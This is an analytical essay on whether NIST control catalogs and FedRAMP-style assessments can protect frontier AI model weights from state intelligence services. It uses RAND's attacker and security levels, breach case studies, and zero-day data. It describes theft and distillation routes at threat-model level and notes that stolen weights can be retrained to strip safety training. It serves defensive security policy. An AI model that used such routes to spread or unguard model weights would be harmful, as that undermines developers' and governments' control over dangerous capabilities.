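# Limits of compliance-based security against state-level theft of AI capability

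## Model weights, state attackers and control catalogs

In compliance-based security, an organization chooses measures to protect its computer systems from a published list, puts them in place, and has an assessor check the result. US federal agencies must work this way, and many people now urge the companies that build the most capable AI models to do the same. The usual list, or control catalog, is Special Publication 800-53 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Well-maintained controls will stop many thieves. It is less clear whether they will stop the intelligence service of a major state, partly because it can spend years on one target, and partly because a state can sometimes acquire an AI model's capabilities without breaking into anything.

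### What a thief gets

Model weights are the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training until a large AI model does its job well. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organization RAND prioritized the weights over a developer's other assets because they combine all the expensive ingredients of a model: computing power, training data, and accumulated improvements in method. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the file gets the weights without having to assemble those ingredients.

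A stolen copy of the weights is also useful immediately, because the model is already trained. The developer's account checks, usage monitoring and filters run on its own servers, so they don't apply to the copy. The copy does retain any caution the developer trained into the model, but whoever holds the weights can remove it with further training.

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs the computing power to run the model and its architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. In 2024, the computing power cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of text, and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. A state that wants to use the model heavily would also need engineers who can spread a file of several terabytes across many chips, and software to serve the model to users and connect it to other tools. These requirements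 are not unusual, but they make the stolen file worth far more to a government with data centers than to a small group with a few graphics cards.

The size of the weights helps the defender, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a short document or an architecture that an engineer has memorized. Most people who work with a model also don't need to read its weights. They need only to send inputs and get outputs, and a developer can build an interface that allows nothing else. But a commercial developer sells access to its model over the internet, so it can't keep the weights on a system that is disconnected from it. RAND cited leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, and judged that at least one, and perhaps both, ranked among the best in existence when it leaked beyond recovery.

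Even perfect protection of the weights file leaves other ways to obtain a model's capabilities. One is distillation, which means training another model on the first one's outputs so that it picks up some of the same abilities. Another is independent replication, which means building a comparable model with one's own research and computing power.

### RAND's scales of attack and defense

To work out what it would take to protect model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and collected 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways an attacker could get closer to the weights. It included a vector if there was evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public.

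RAND's 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four are more or less conventional hacking: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. Running unauthorized code includes exploiting zero-days, software flaws that an attacker can use before the maker knows of them or has a fix. The other five cover attacks specific to AI (RAND puts distillation here), access to data or networks that are hard to reach, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates. An insider misuses legitimate access, and a coerced insider does so for a state because of threats or pressure on them or their family.

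Many of these categories are independent paths to the same file, so a developer can't make up for a weakness in one by spending more on another. Excellent software security, for example, doesn't protect against a bribed employee. The experts judged eight of the vectors likely infeasible for ordinary hackers and criminals but feasible for at least one of the two strongest classes of attacker. A company that has only defended itself against criminals may never have considered them.

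RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and paired each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to thwart it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel on protecting the know-how behind training, reprints the definitions in full. The figures in these definitions are rough ceilings for a single operation.

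| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Who this includes | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates; also insiders, who have less money but real access | SL3 |
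| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states prioritize most | SL5 |

An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. It also has expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, infrastructure built over decades, legal cover, and the ability to intercept communications. Each class includes the capacities of those below it, so a state running an OC5 operation can use insiders too.

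The classes describe operations, and one state can run several kinds. According to the definitions, the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for their few most important targets. A developer's exposure to OC5 therefore depends a good deal on whether a government considers its model one of those targets.

These numbers are informed estimates, and much of what they describe is secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. The interviewees agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do, but much less about OC4 and OC5 attackers. The feasibility scores for each vector also assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic protection, so they aren't the odds of success against a hardened laboratory.

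RAND defines its highest security level more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 through SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching attacks, or most of them, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. RAND requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, where the weights must also stay on a completely isolated network except when in production use. In 2024 it wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It also judged it infeasible at the time to protect any model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, and thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. A separate effort, the SL5 Standard, has since tried to specify that level. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system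 could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, but they do include existing standards. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, a shorter set of requirements for contractors who handle sensitive government information. SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US program for approving cloud services, which is based on SP 800-53. Each standard is one entry among dozens. The lists also include red-teaming, in which skilled people are authorized to try to defeat a system's defenses as a real adversary would. Under RAND's scheme, a company could therefore comply fully with FedRAMP High and still be well short of SL4.

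### How SP 800-53 works

The current edition of the catalog, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is 492 pages long and groups its controls into 20 families, such as Access Control, Personnel Security, and Supply Chain Risk Management. Each control describes a safeguard that an organization should have, but the organization has a lot of freedom in how to provide it. Many controls have enhancements that add to or strengthen the basic requirement, and an organization that selects an enhancement must also implement the base control. The families are in alphabetical order, and the numbering does not indicate importance.

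Many controls also contain blanks for the organization to fill in. For instance, the control on audit record storage requires enough space to meet a retention period that the organization sets. The organization's choice then becomes part of the control, and assessors judge the implementation against the completed statement.

Few organizations would implement the entire catalog. An organization rates its system as low, moderate or high impact, according to how much harm a security failure would do, and takes the matching baseline. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* defines these three baselines and a separate one for privacy. The low baseline has 149 controls and enhancements and the high baseline has 370, by the count of myctrl.tools, an online index of the catalog. NIST presents all the baselines as starting points and concedes that no single set of controls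 covers every concern in every situation. The organization therefore tailors its baseline by adding, dropping or adjusting controls to suit its mission, its environment and any credible information about threats. A community with shared needs can also write an overlay, which adds to or changes a baseline for a particular kind of system.

NIST's baselines grade systems by the damage a failure would cause, whereas RAND's levels grade them by the attacker they can withstand. A developer can therefore rate its weights as high impact and implement the high baseline faithfully without anyone establishing whether an OC4 operation would fail. NIST lists foreign intelligence entities among the dangers its catalog addresses, and organizations take threat information into account when they tailor a baseline, but the amount of protection against spies depends on the choices each organization makes.

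NIST also acknowledges the difficulty. Its volume on baselines opens with a 2017 judgment from a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The task force found that the threat to US critical infrastructure was outpacing efforts to fix its weaknesses, and that for at least a decade the country would have to "lean significantly on deterrence" against its most capable adversaries. The task force was assessing infrastructure rather than AI.

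Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, once an organization has selected controls and put them in place, an assessor checks whether each one is implemented correctly, works as intended, and achieves what the security and privacy requirements call for. A senior official then reads the results and decides whether to authorize the system, which means accepting the remaining risk. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. This cycle is mandatory for federal information systems, and private companies can choose to use the catalog.

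### One control, from text to finding

Dual authorization, the rule that one person acting alone can't do something dangerous, shows how this works in practice. It is familiar from bank vaults and missile silos. The catalog lists it as AC-3(2), the second enhancement to the control on access enforcement, and leaves the organization to specify which privileged commands or other actions require it. Under the guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, two authorized people must approve an action before it goes ahead, which reduces the risk from insiders. The guidance also suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion, and considering emergencies in which waiting for a second approval could endanger the public or the environment.

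No NIST baseline includes dual authorization, the requirement that two people approve an action, according to *AC-3*, a page on csf.tools, which indexes the control catalog. A developer could therefore implement all 370 items in the high baseline and still let a single administrator copy the weights. RAND lists approval by several people among its measures for sensitive operations on the weights at SL3, the level meant for criminals and insiders. On this point, the strictest NIST baseline is weaker than the middle level of RAND's scale, and a developer that wants the protection has to add it through tailoring or take it from an overlay.

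Suppose a developer does add it, and fills the blank with "any export of model weights from the storage cluster". An assessor can then check that definite statement using the procedures in SP 800-53A, a companion volume whose current edition NIST (2022) patched in November 2023. The online notes *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* explain its three methods, which are examine, interview and test. Here the assessor might examine the written policy and system settings, interview the administrators who can approve exports, and then have one of them attempt an export without a second approval. If the system blocks the export, and the documents and interviews are consistent with this, the assessor records the control as satisfied.

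If the export goes through, the assessor records a deficiency. The developer can fix it immediately or enter it in a plan of action and milestones, which is a schedule of repairs. The official who authorizes the system sees the assessor's report and the plan, and may let the system run before the repair is made.

How well the control protects the weights from copying depends largely on what the developer writes in the blank. If the developer had written "deletion of model weights" instead, the same assessor could have followed the same steps and reached the same favorable finding, but the weights would have been no harder to copy than before.

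### NIST's overlays for AI

No baseline was written with model weights in mind, and NIST has been working on overlays to fill the gap. It published a concept paper on August 14, 2025, under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On October 20, 2026, it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), or COSIS, because an executive order of September 29, 2026, tells federal departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Despite the new name, the project covers the same ordinary AI systems as before, and NIST left its earlier documents unaltered.

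The scope covers specific components of AI systems, including training data and model weights. The five proposed use cases are using and adapting generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and security controls for AI developers. For the last, which matters most for weight theft, NIST (2025) proposed to map SP 800-53 onto two existing sets of practices, one for secure software development (SP 800-218A) and one for managing the misuse of powerful models (the draft AI 800-1).

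Progress has been slow. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it instead released an annotated outline for a workshop. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to release drafts of an overview and of the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter of the fiscal year (April to June 2026), further drafts through 2026 and 2027, and the finished series in 2027 if resources allowed. The project's page, updated in October 2026, still listed only the concept paper and the outline as project documents.

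The outline's two examples are fairly modest systems, a model that predicts when machines will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants. Some of the sample controls would also matter to a frontier developer, such as least privilege, which limits each user to the access their work requires, and preventing unauthorized data transfers out of a network. But the overlays assume a moderate-impact AI system whose owner has already implemented the moderate baseline. That level seems reasonable for résumé screening but low for the weights of a frontier model, even by NIST's own method of grading by harm. NIST asked for comments on the assumption and said it would revisit it. Because the assumption is in the overview volume, it will carry over to the overlay for AI developers unless NIST changes it.

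## What passing a security assessment proves

Suppose NIST finishes its overlay for AI developers, and a developer adopts every control in it and passes the assessment. Should a government then believe that a rival state's best intelligence service can't get the model? The argument that it shouldn't has three premises:

1. A control catalog lists protections against known kinds of failure, and an assessment checks that those protections are present.
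2. The top intelligence services have ways in that the listed protections don't reliably stop.
3. A model's capability can also spread without anyone breaking in.

The first two premises support the conclusion that compliance can't prove that a developer is safe from such states. The third supports a separate conclusion, that even perfect security for the weights wouldn't by itself prevent proliferation, the spread of a capability to actors who didn't have it.

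Neither conclusion implies that controls are useless or that a compliant developer will lose its weights. A developer that complies with the catalog could be safe from every attacker, but the certificate wouldn't be a good reason to believe that it is.

A threat can be "beyond the catalog" in two senses. In the first, a relevant control exists but the attacker defeats it. A developer may install every security update on the day it appears and still lose its weights to a zero-day, which has no update yet. It may vet its staff carefully and still employ an engineer whose family a foreign government is threatening. In the second, there is no breach for a control to stop, as when a rival laboratory works out for itself how to train a comparable model. Distillation mostly fits this second sense too, since the rival can collect outputs through an ordinary customer account, although the developer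 can watch for such accounts and close them.

The two cases need different remedies. A stronger control, or another layer behind it, may stop an attacker who would have defeated the original control, but spending more on securing the weights does nothing against a rival who never breaks in.

Neither sense covers a control that the catalog omits or that the baselines don't require, such as dual authorization. NIST can fix an omission by adding the control. Some of the best-known security failures were omissions or neglect, so they are weaker evidence for the argument than they appear.

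### Present, working, and working against whom

Security assessors check that a control is present and that it works as intended. A control that meets both conditions can still fail against a particular attacker, and the standard procedures don't determine whether it would.

One example is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies that relate security measures to real incidents. In one, on Microsoft accounts, multi-factor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99%. In another, on Google accounts, a version tied to the user's device prevented 94% of attacks that began with phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up access) but only 76% of targeted attacks. The same control, working as designed, therefore failed four times as often against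 targeted attacks (24% versus 6%), yet an assessor would have recorded the same favorable finding in both cases. Both figures are little guide to how well the control would work against an OC5 operation.

NIST's volume on baselines lists several assumptions that the baselines do not address. Two of these are that the organization faces insider threats and that it faces advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-funded adversaries who pursue a target for a long time. Where either applies, NIST expects that the organization will probably need additional controls from the catalog. A frontier AI developer has to assume that both apply, so the high baseline was never meant to be enough for it, even when implemented faithfully and assessed honestly. This guidance from the catalog's own publisher is probably the best single piece of evidence for the first conclusion.

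### What a sample can miss

Assessors often check a sample of a system instead of all of it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 servers, 5 of which someone has misconfigured, and an assessor picks 25 at random. The first bad server has a 975 in 1,000 chance of falling outside the sample. If it does, the second has a 974 in 999 chance, and so on for all five:

(975/1000) × (974/999) × (973/998) × (972/997) × (971/996) ≈ 0.88

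The assessor has an 88% chance of missing all of them and truthfully reporting that every server examined was fine. To cut that chance to 5%, the assessor would have to check about 450 servers.

Samples are much better at catching widespread problems. If 50 of the 1,000 servers were misconfigured, the same sample of 25 would miss them all only about 27% of the time. If a faulty template had misconfigured all 1,000, the assessor would find the problem on the first server checked. An assessor can therefore learn a lot from 25 servers about whether a company generally follows its policy, but an intruder needs only one exception, and an OC4 operation can spend a year looking for it.

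Software can partly fix this weakness by comparing every server's settings with the approved ones each day, and a company that can train a frontier model can run such software. But it will find only departures from settings that somebody thought to specify, and it can't determine whether the second person approving an export of the weights reads the request.

### Microsoft and the stolen key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that investigators have linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's cloud email service. It reached the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. According to the news organization ProPublica, the government version of the service that the group breached already had an authorization from FedRAMP, the US government's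 approval program for cloud services.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest public account. The Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, found that the group behind the intrusion had a Microsoft signing key, a secret that let it pass as a legitimate user. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after an outage linked to the process, and it had no system to warn staff that a key was getting old. The key belonged to the consumer service, but a separate flaw let it also open government and business accounts.

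The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, through an alert its own staff had written. The alert relied on logs that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive license. Microsoft then investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, but nine months later it still didn't know.

The case supports the view that approval proves little about a provider's security. The Board found that the government's compliance requirements did not consistently include sound key management, so a provider could neglect it and still pass an assessment. It recommended that NIST update SP 800-53 to cover this risk better and that FedRAMP periodically re-examine its older authorizations.

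The case is much weaker evidence that top state services can beat good controls. The Board called the intrusion preventable and blamed a series of avoidable errors. At least one major cloud provider already used each of the technical practices the Board recommended, and Microsoft's competitors had strengthened their identity systems after a 2009 campaign that Google connects to the same group. A better list of required controls, properly enforced, might well have stopped the intrusion or cut it short, but this is uncertain because nobody has established how the key got out. Replacing keys often makes a stolen key useless fairly soon, but a thief who still has access can take the next one.

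### The OPM breach

The breach of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), disclosed in 2015, fits the argument even less well, because OPM had not been passing its assessments. In November 2014, before anyone had discovered the breach, the agency's inspector general reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for security authorization that year were running without a valid one, and recommended that OPM consider shutting them down. The intruders, whom US officials linked to China, took background-investigation records on about 21.5 million people, which a foreign intelligence service could use to find people to pressure.

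The agency in this case failed to comply, so a defender of control catalogs can fairly cite it as support. The auditors did their job but had no power to make the agency act, and an assessment doesn't protect anything if nobody has to act on it.

### How an authorization can outrun its evidence

FedRAMP had a similar problem with Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a Microsoft suite for sensitive government data. ProPublica reconstructed the review in 2026 from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Microsoft's application reached FedRAMP in April 2020. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers, but didn't get the detail they wanted. By October 2023 they had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, and FedRAMP broke it off.

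A new team tried again in 2024 to review Microsoft's GCC High suite. It managed to examine only two of the suite's many services, found fundamental problems with how quickly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." FedRAMP still authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The team reasoned that a refusal would disrupt agencies, which had been allowed to use GCC High during the long review.

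Microsoft disputes much of this. It says it supplied comprehensive documentation, FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, and the product meets the requirements. A badly documented system can still be secure, but the authorization isn't evidence either way, because FedRAMP granted it largely for other reasons.

Companies that make cloud products hire and pay the firms that assess those products for FedRAMP. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms that assessed GCC High had privately admitted they couldn't get the information they needed to assess it properly. One of them, Kratos, stands by its work and denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, sees no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical standards.

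An assessor who compares a system with its security plan can easily miss a risk that the plan leaves out. Microsoft used engineers based in China to help maintain GCC High, but the written security plan it gave the Justice Department didn't mention them. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about the engineers by other means before 2020, but a department employee told ProPublica that officials there learned of them from the press. Microsoft has since stopped using China-based engineers to help maintain government systems.

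The first premise is too generous, because passing an assessment doesn't always establish that the controls are present. For GCC High, the government's own reviewers couldn't confirm that they were. The General Services Administration now says that FedRAMP's job is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. A FedRAMP authorization is therefore not a government claim that the service is secure.

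### Do certified organizations suffer fewer incidents?

Individual breaches can't show how often certification works, because nobody reports the break-ins it prevents. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme offers something closer to a test. It covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, user access control, and defenses against malware. Organizations assess themselves for the standard certificate, and an independent tester checks their systems for the "Plus" version.

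Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK government, cites 2022 data showing that, among organizations with the same insurance policy, those with a Cyber Essentials certificate made 80% fewer claims than those without one. In October 2024 a UK government minister put the figure at 92%. *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals*, a UK government press release from February 2026, also gives 92%, as the result for the previous year, but does not explain the calculation.

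Certification is voluntary, and careful organizations are more likely to seek it. Certified organizations told Pye Tait Consulting that they would very probably have put the controls in place anyway. The insurance bundled with certification is also open only to organizations with an annual turnover under £20 million, so the data may not apply well to large companies. Still, selection could explain the whole 80% difference in claims only if the organizations that seek certification were five times less prone to claims for other reasons, which seems a lot. Certification, or the work that goes into it, probably prevents some incidents.

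The evaluation's own survey is weaker evidence. It compared 606 current and former certificate holders with 516 organizations that had never held a certificate, but it recruited the first group largely through the bodies that sell certification, and it didn't match the two groups. Its main finding on protection, that 82% of certificate holders were confident the controls helped against common threats, measures confidence rather than protection. Among respondents who use the scheme to manage risk from suppliers, only 8% had noticed a reduction in incidents, 35% had not, and the rest couldn't tell. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does cite one firm whose incidents dropped by about 80% after it required certification across a large supply chain, but a single before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

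The evaluation also relies on a technical study, which found that the five controls fully or partly mitigated 98.5% of the relevant flaws in a sample. Woods and Seymour explain that this is not the share of attacks stopped. The study sampled flaws at random from a list of about ten thousand, whereas attackers choose flaws that are worth the effort and only ever use around 5% of those known. The study also assumed that companies install updates on time, which they often don't.

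Data on individual controls also suggest that an organization can have a control without benefiting from it. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matched clients' answers to security questionnaires with claims from November 2020 to November 2021. Clients who used multi-factor authentication in all three situations covered by the questionnaire were 1.4 times less likely to have an incident. Using it only for administrators' accounts had no discernible benefit.

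The most impressive result was for automated hardening, in which software enforces secure settings across a company's systems. Clients without it were 5.58 times more likely to have an incident. But 96% of clients said they had it, and the few that didn't may well have had many other weaknesses too. Marsh McLennan considered each control in isolation, so it couldn't separate the effect of hardening from the effects of those other weaknesses.

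Woods and Seymour conclude from the 18 studies that how an organization implements a control matters more than whether it has one, and they doubt that laws mandating specific controls would reduce risk much. The UK insurance figures suggest that this view is a little too pessimistic, at least for small organizations and basic protections.

None of this evidence covers state-level attackers. Cyber Essentials is designed to stop common attacks that use tools anyone can find online, and insurance claims record only losses that the victim noticed. A spy who copies a file of model weights leaves the original in place, demands no ransom and interrupts no business, so the theft could go unnoticed and never appear in the claims data.

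### The best case for catalogs

One argument for control catalogs is that they address the ways attackers usually get in. Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk* describes an analysis of the forensic reports behind insurance claims, which found that stolen credentials, combined with a failure to enforce multi-factor authentication, were the root cause of around 40 to 60% of incidents. Most of the others involved known flaws that attackers used within about a month of publication, before the victim had installed the update. Zero-days were not the main problem. A company that reliably applied the routine controls in a catalog would have avoided most of these incidents.

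Most of those attackers were presumably criminals, but state services also like an easy way in. The Cyber Safety Review Board recounts that when Microsoft canceled the stolen key in 2023, the group turned almost at once to phishing the same mailboxes. A developer that does the basics well closes off easy routes and forces a state to use something scarcer, such as a zero-day or a recruited employee. Even a major power has to ration OC5 operations, so controls can reduce the number of state attacks that succeed, though they don't make any developer safe from the most determined one.

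Lists also make duties enforceable, because it is much easier to penalize a company for claiming a control it doesn't have than for being insufficiently secure. The US Justice Department has indicted a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture for allegedly misleading federal agencies about a cloud platform's compliance with FedRAMP standards; she has pleaded not guilty. A list can also lead an organization to check things it had neglected. One Cyber Essentials user told Pye Tait Consulting that the scheme had drawn attention to 500 or 600 machines near the end of their supported life, which nobody would otherwise have been watching.

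The defenders' strongest point is that critics often attack the use of SP 800-53 as a fixed checklist, which NIST itself rejects. NIST expects organizations to assess their own risks before they tailor a baseline, and an organization that drops a control must record its reason and get a responsible official's approval. The catalog also includes penetration testing, in which testers look for weaknesses that nobody has listed. A developer that did all this carefully, and named a top intelligence service as its threat, could build far stronger security than the high baseline provides while still following SP 800-53.

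That is a good defense of the catalog, but not of relying on the certificate. NIST also lets organizations weigh cost, schedule and performance when they tailor the controls, so two developers could both truthfully claim to comply with SP 800-53 when one had planned for criminals and the other for an OC5 operation. To decide how far to trust either developer, a government would need to know which attacker it had in mind, which controls it had added for that attacker, and whether anyone of comparable skill had tried to get past them.

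## Attacks through undiscovered software flaws

The zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about, is the best documented way a top intelligence service might get into a well-run company. Security updates start when somebody tells the maker about a flaw. The maker writes a fix, customers install it, and an assessor can check that they did. If an attacker finds the flaw first and keeps it secret, this process doesn't start. A catalog can't list the flaw in advance either, because anyone who knew enough to write the entry could have reported the flaw to the maker.

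Software makers can't remove every flaw before release. The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and ten to a hundred times fewer after thorough review. A thoroughly reviewed product with ten million lines would still contain 300 to 20,000 bugs. Many would be harmless, but an attacker may need only one that isn't. Known flaws are enough to attack organizations that fall behind on updates, and the study adds that attackers use zero-days against those that keep up.

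### Making an unknown flaw less useful

Suppose a state has a zero-day in the appliance that a developer's staff use to reach the office network from home. The zero-day is useless against that developer if it has already removed the appliance. Otherwise, the intruder gets onto the office network but still has to cross into the separate network that holds the model weights. Least privilege limits what the intruder can do with any account it takes over, and monitoring gives the developer a chance to notice the intrusion.

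SP 800-53 covers all of these measures, and none of them requires anyone to know about the flaw. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-days, recommends much the same measures and tells defenders to prepare for "when, not if" an intruder gets in. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's program to fix critical software, argues that the controls published by NIST and the UK's NCSC now matter more, because they improve security without depending on any one patch arriving in time.

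Recovery controls help less with model weights than with most other assets, because nothing can recall a copy once an intruder has taken it. Backups only help restore files that were deleted, and expelling the intruder only protects later models.

The controls that contain an intruder, such as firewalls, remote-access appliances and the permission systems inside computers, are themselves software, so they can have zero-days too.

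### The zero-days that investigators catch

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) breaks down who used them. Google could name a definite or likely user for only 42:

| User | Zero-days in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Commercial spyware vendors and their customers | 18 |
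| State espionage groups | 15 |
| Criminals | 9 |
| Unknown | 48 |

State espionage groups therefore account for 17% of the total and 36% of those with a known user. The true share is probably higher, because most of the spyware vendors Google tracks sell primarily to states, according to a Google engineer who spoke to The Record. If all 18 of the vendors' zero-days were for state customers, states would account for 33 of the 42 with a known user. Charrier and colleagues tied at least 10 zero-days to groups linked to China, more than to any other state.

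These figures include only zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed, and all 90 now have patches. The flaws an OC5 operation values most are the least likely to be among them, so the count is a poor guide to what the top services are keeping secret. It does suggest that attackers choose their targets. Most companies will rarely face a zero-day before the software's maker knows about it, but a frontier AI developer is a more obvious target.

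Stolen credentials were the leading cause in insurance claims, but software flaws are the most common way in among the incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigates. The difference may reflect which victims buy insurance and which call in Mandiant. Both datasets include flaws that already had patches, so neither measures zero-days separately.

Attackers often target security products. Of the 90 zero-days, 21 were in security and networking products. Google attributed some of the 90 to state espionage groups, and just over half of those were in such products or in other devices at the edge of a network. Most of these devices can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders. A firewall that a developer installs to satisfy a control can therefore give a state a way in that is hard to detect.

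Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's nuclear program, is the best-known state campaign to rely on zero-days. Its operators used four zero-days in Microsoft software, according to Ablon and Bogart. Installing every available update would not have closed these flaws, whereas better key management might have stopped the 2023 Microsoft intrusion.

In 2025, Chinese espionage operators using malware called BRICKSTORM broke into technology companies and stole intellectual property, which may have included source code and development documents. Charrier and colleagues warn that the operators could search this material for new flaws and use them against the companies' customers. An AI developer could therefore be exposed, through no fault of its own, because a supplier's source code had been stolen.

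### How long a flaw stays secret

The best public data on secret flaws are about a decade old. Ablon and Bogart got access to a research group's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits (code that takes advantage of such flaws) from 2002 to 2016. They call the group BUSBY. More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public when the records ended.

On average, an exploit and the flaw it used survived 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and a quarter more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stock of flaws, so a service holding 20 could expect to lose roughly one a year. BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit after finding a usable flaw.

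An attacker could therefore plan an operation of a year or more around one flaw and be fairly confident that the flaw would still work at the end. Ablon and Bogart concluded that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. The data come from a single group, though, and the flaws that BUSBY bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average.

Keeping exploits ready to use is expensive, because flaws get fixed and software changes. In a separate report, RAND estimated that a program to maintain at least five working cyber weapons would cost about $125 million to $375 million over five years. Even the low end, $25 million a year, is more than twice the budget of an OC4 operation. A major state can spread that cost over many operations, whereas a smaller group would have to buy what it needed or find a cheaper method of attack.

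### Barriers that fail together

Since any one barrier may contain an unknown flaw, RAND's higher security levels require several independent layers. Suppose three barriers protect the weights, and each has a 10% chance of failing against a particular attack. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If all three barriers run on the same operating system, and flaws in it account for nearly all of each barrier's 10% chance of failure, one zero-day opens all three. The chance of total failure then approaches 10%, a hundred times the figure for independent barriers. Even if the shared component has only a 1% chance of failing, and separate flaws make up the rest of each barrier's 10%, the chance that all three fail is about 1.1%, still eleven times the figure for independent barriers.

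Barriers can also fail together without sharing any software. If one attacker in ten is skilled enough to defeat all three barriers and the other nine can't defeat any, each barrier fails against the same 10% of attackers. A developer that measured each barrier against ordinary attackers and multiplied the results would badly underestimate the risk from a top intelligence service. In all these cases, an assessor who checked the barriers one at a time could truthfully report three working controls.

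Risk also builds up over time. If a state has a 10% chance of stealing the weights in any one year, and that chance stays the same from year to year, the chance of at least one theft in five years is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%

To keep the five-year risk to 10%, the developer would have to cut the yearly risk to about 2%. A particular model may be obsolete within five years, but the developer will then be protecting its successors, often with much of the same infrastructure.

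### AI models that find zero-days

Finding zero-days used to take scarce human experts. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that one of Anthropic's models had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025.

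A month later, Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely because of these skills, Anthropic withheld the model from general release and started Project Glasswing, which gave access only to organizations that maintain important software, for defensive work.

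Some researchers doubted that withholding Mythos would achieve much. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) describes tests by the security firm AISLE in which free, openly available models detected several of the flaws Mythos had found. But AISLE had shown those models the sections of code that contained the flaws. A real attacker would have to find the right section among millions of lines, and a security executive told Nolan that finding it was a large part of what made the Mythos results impressive.

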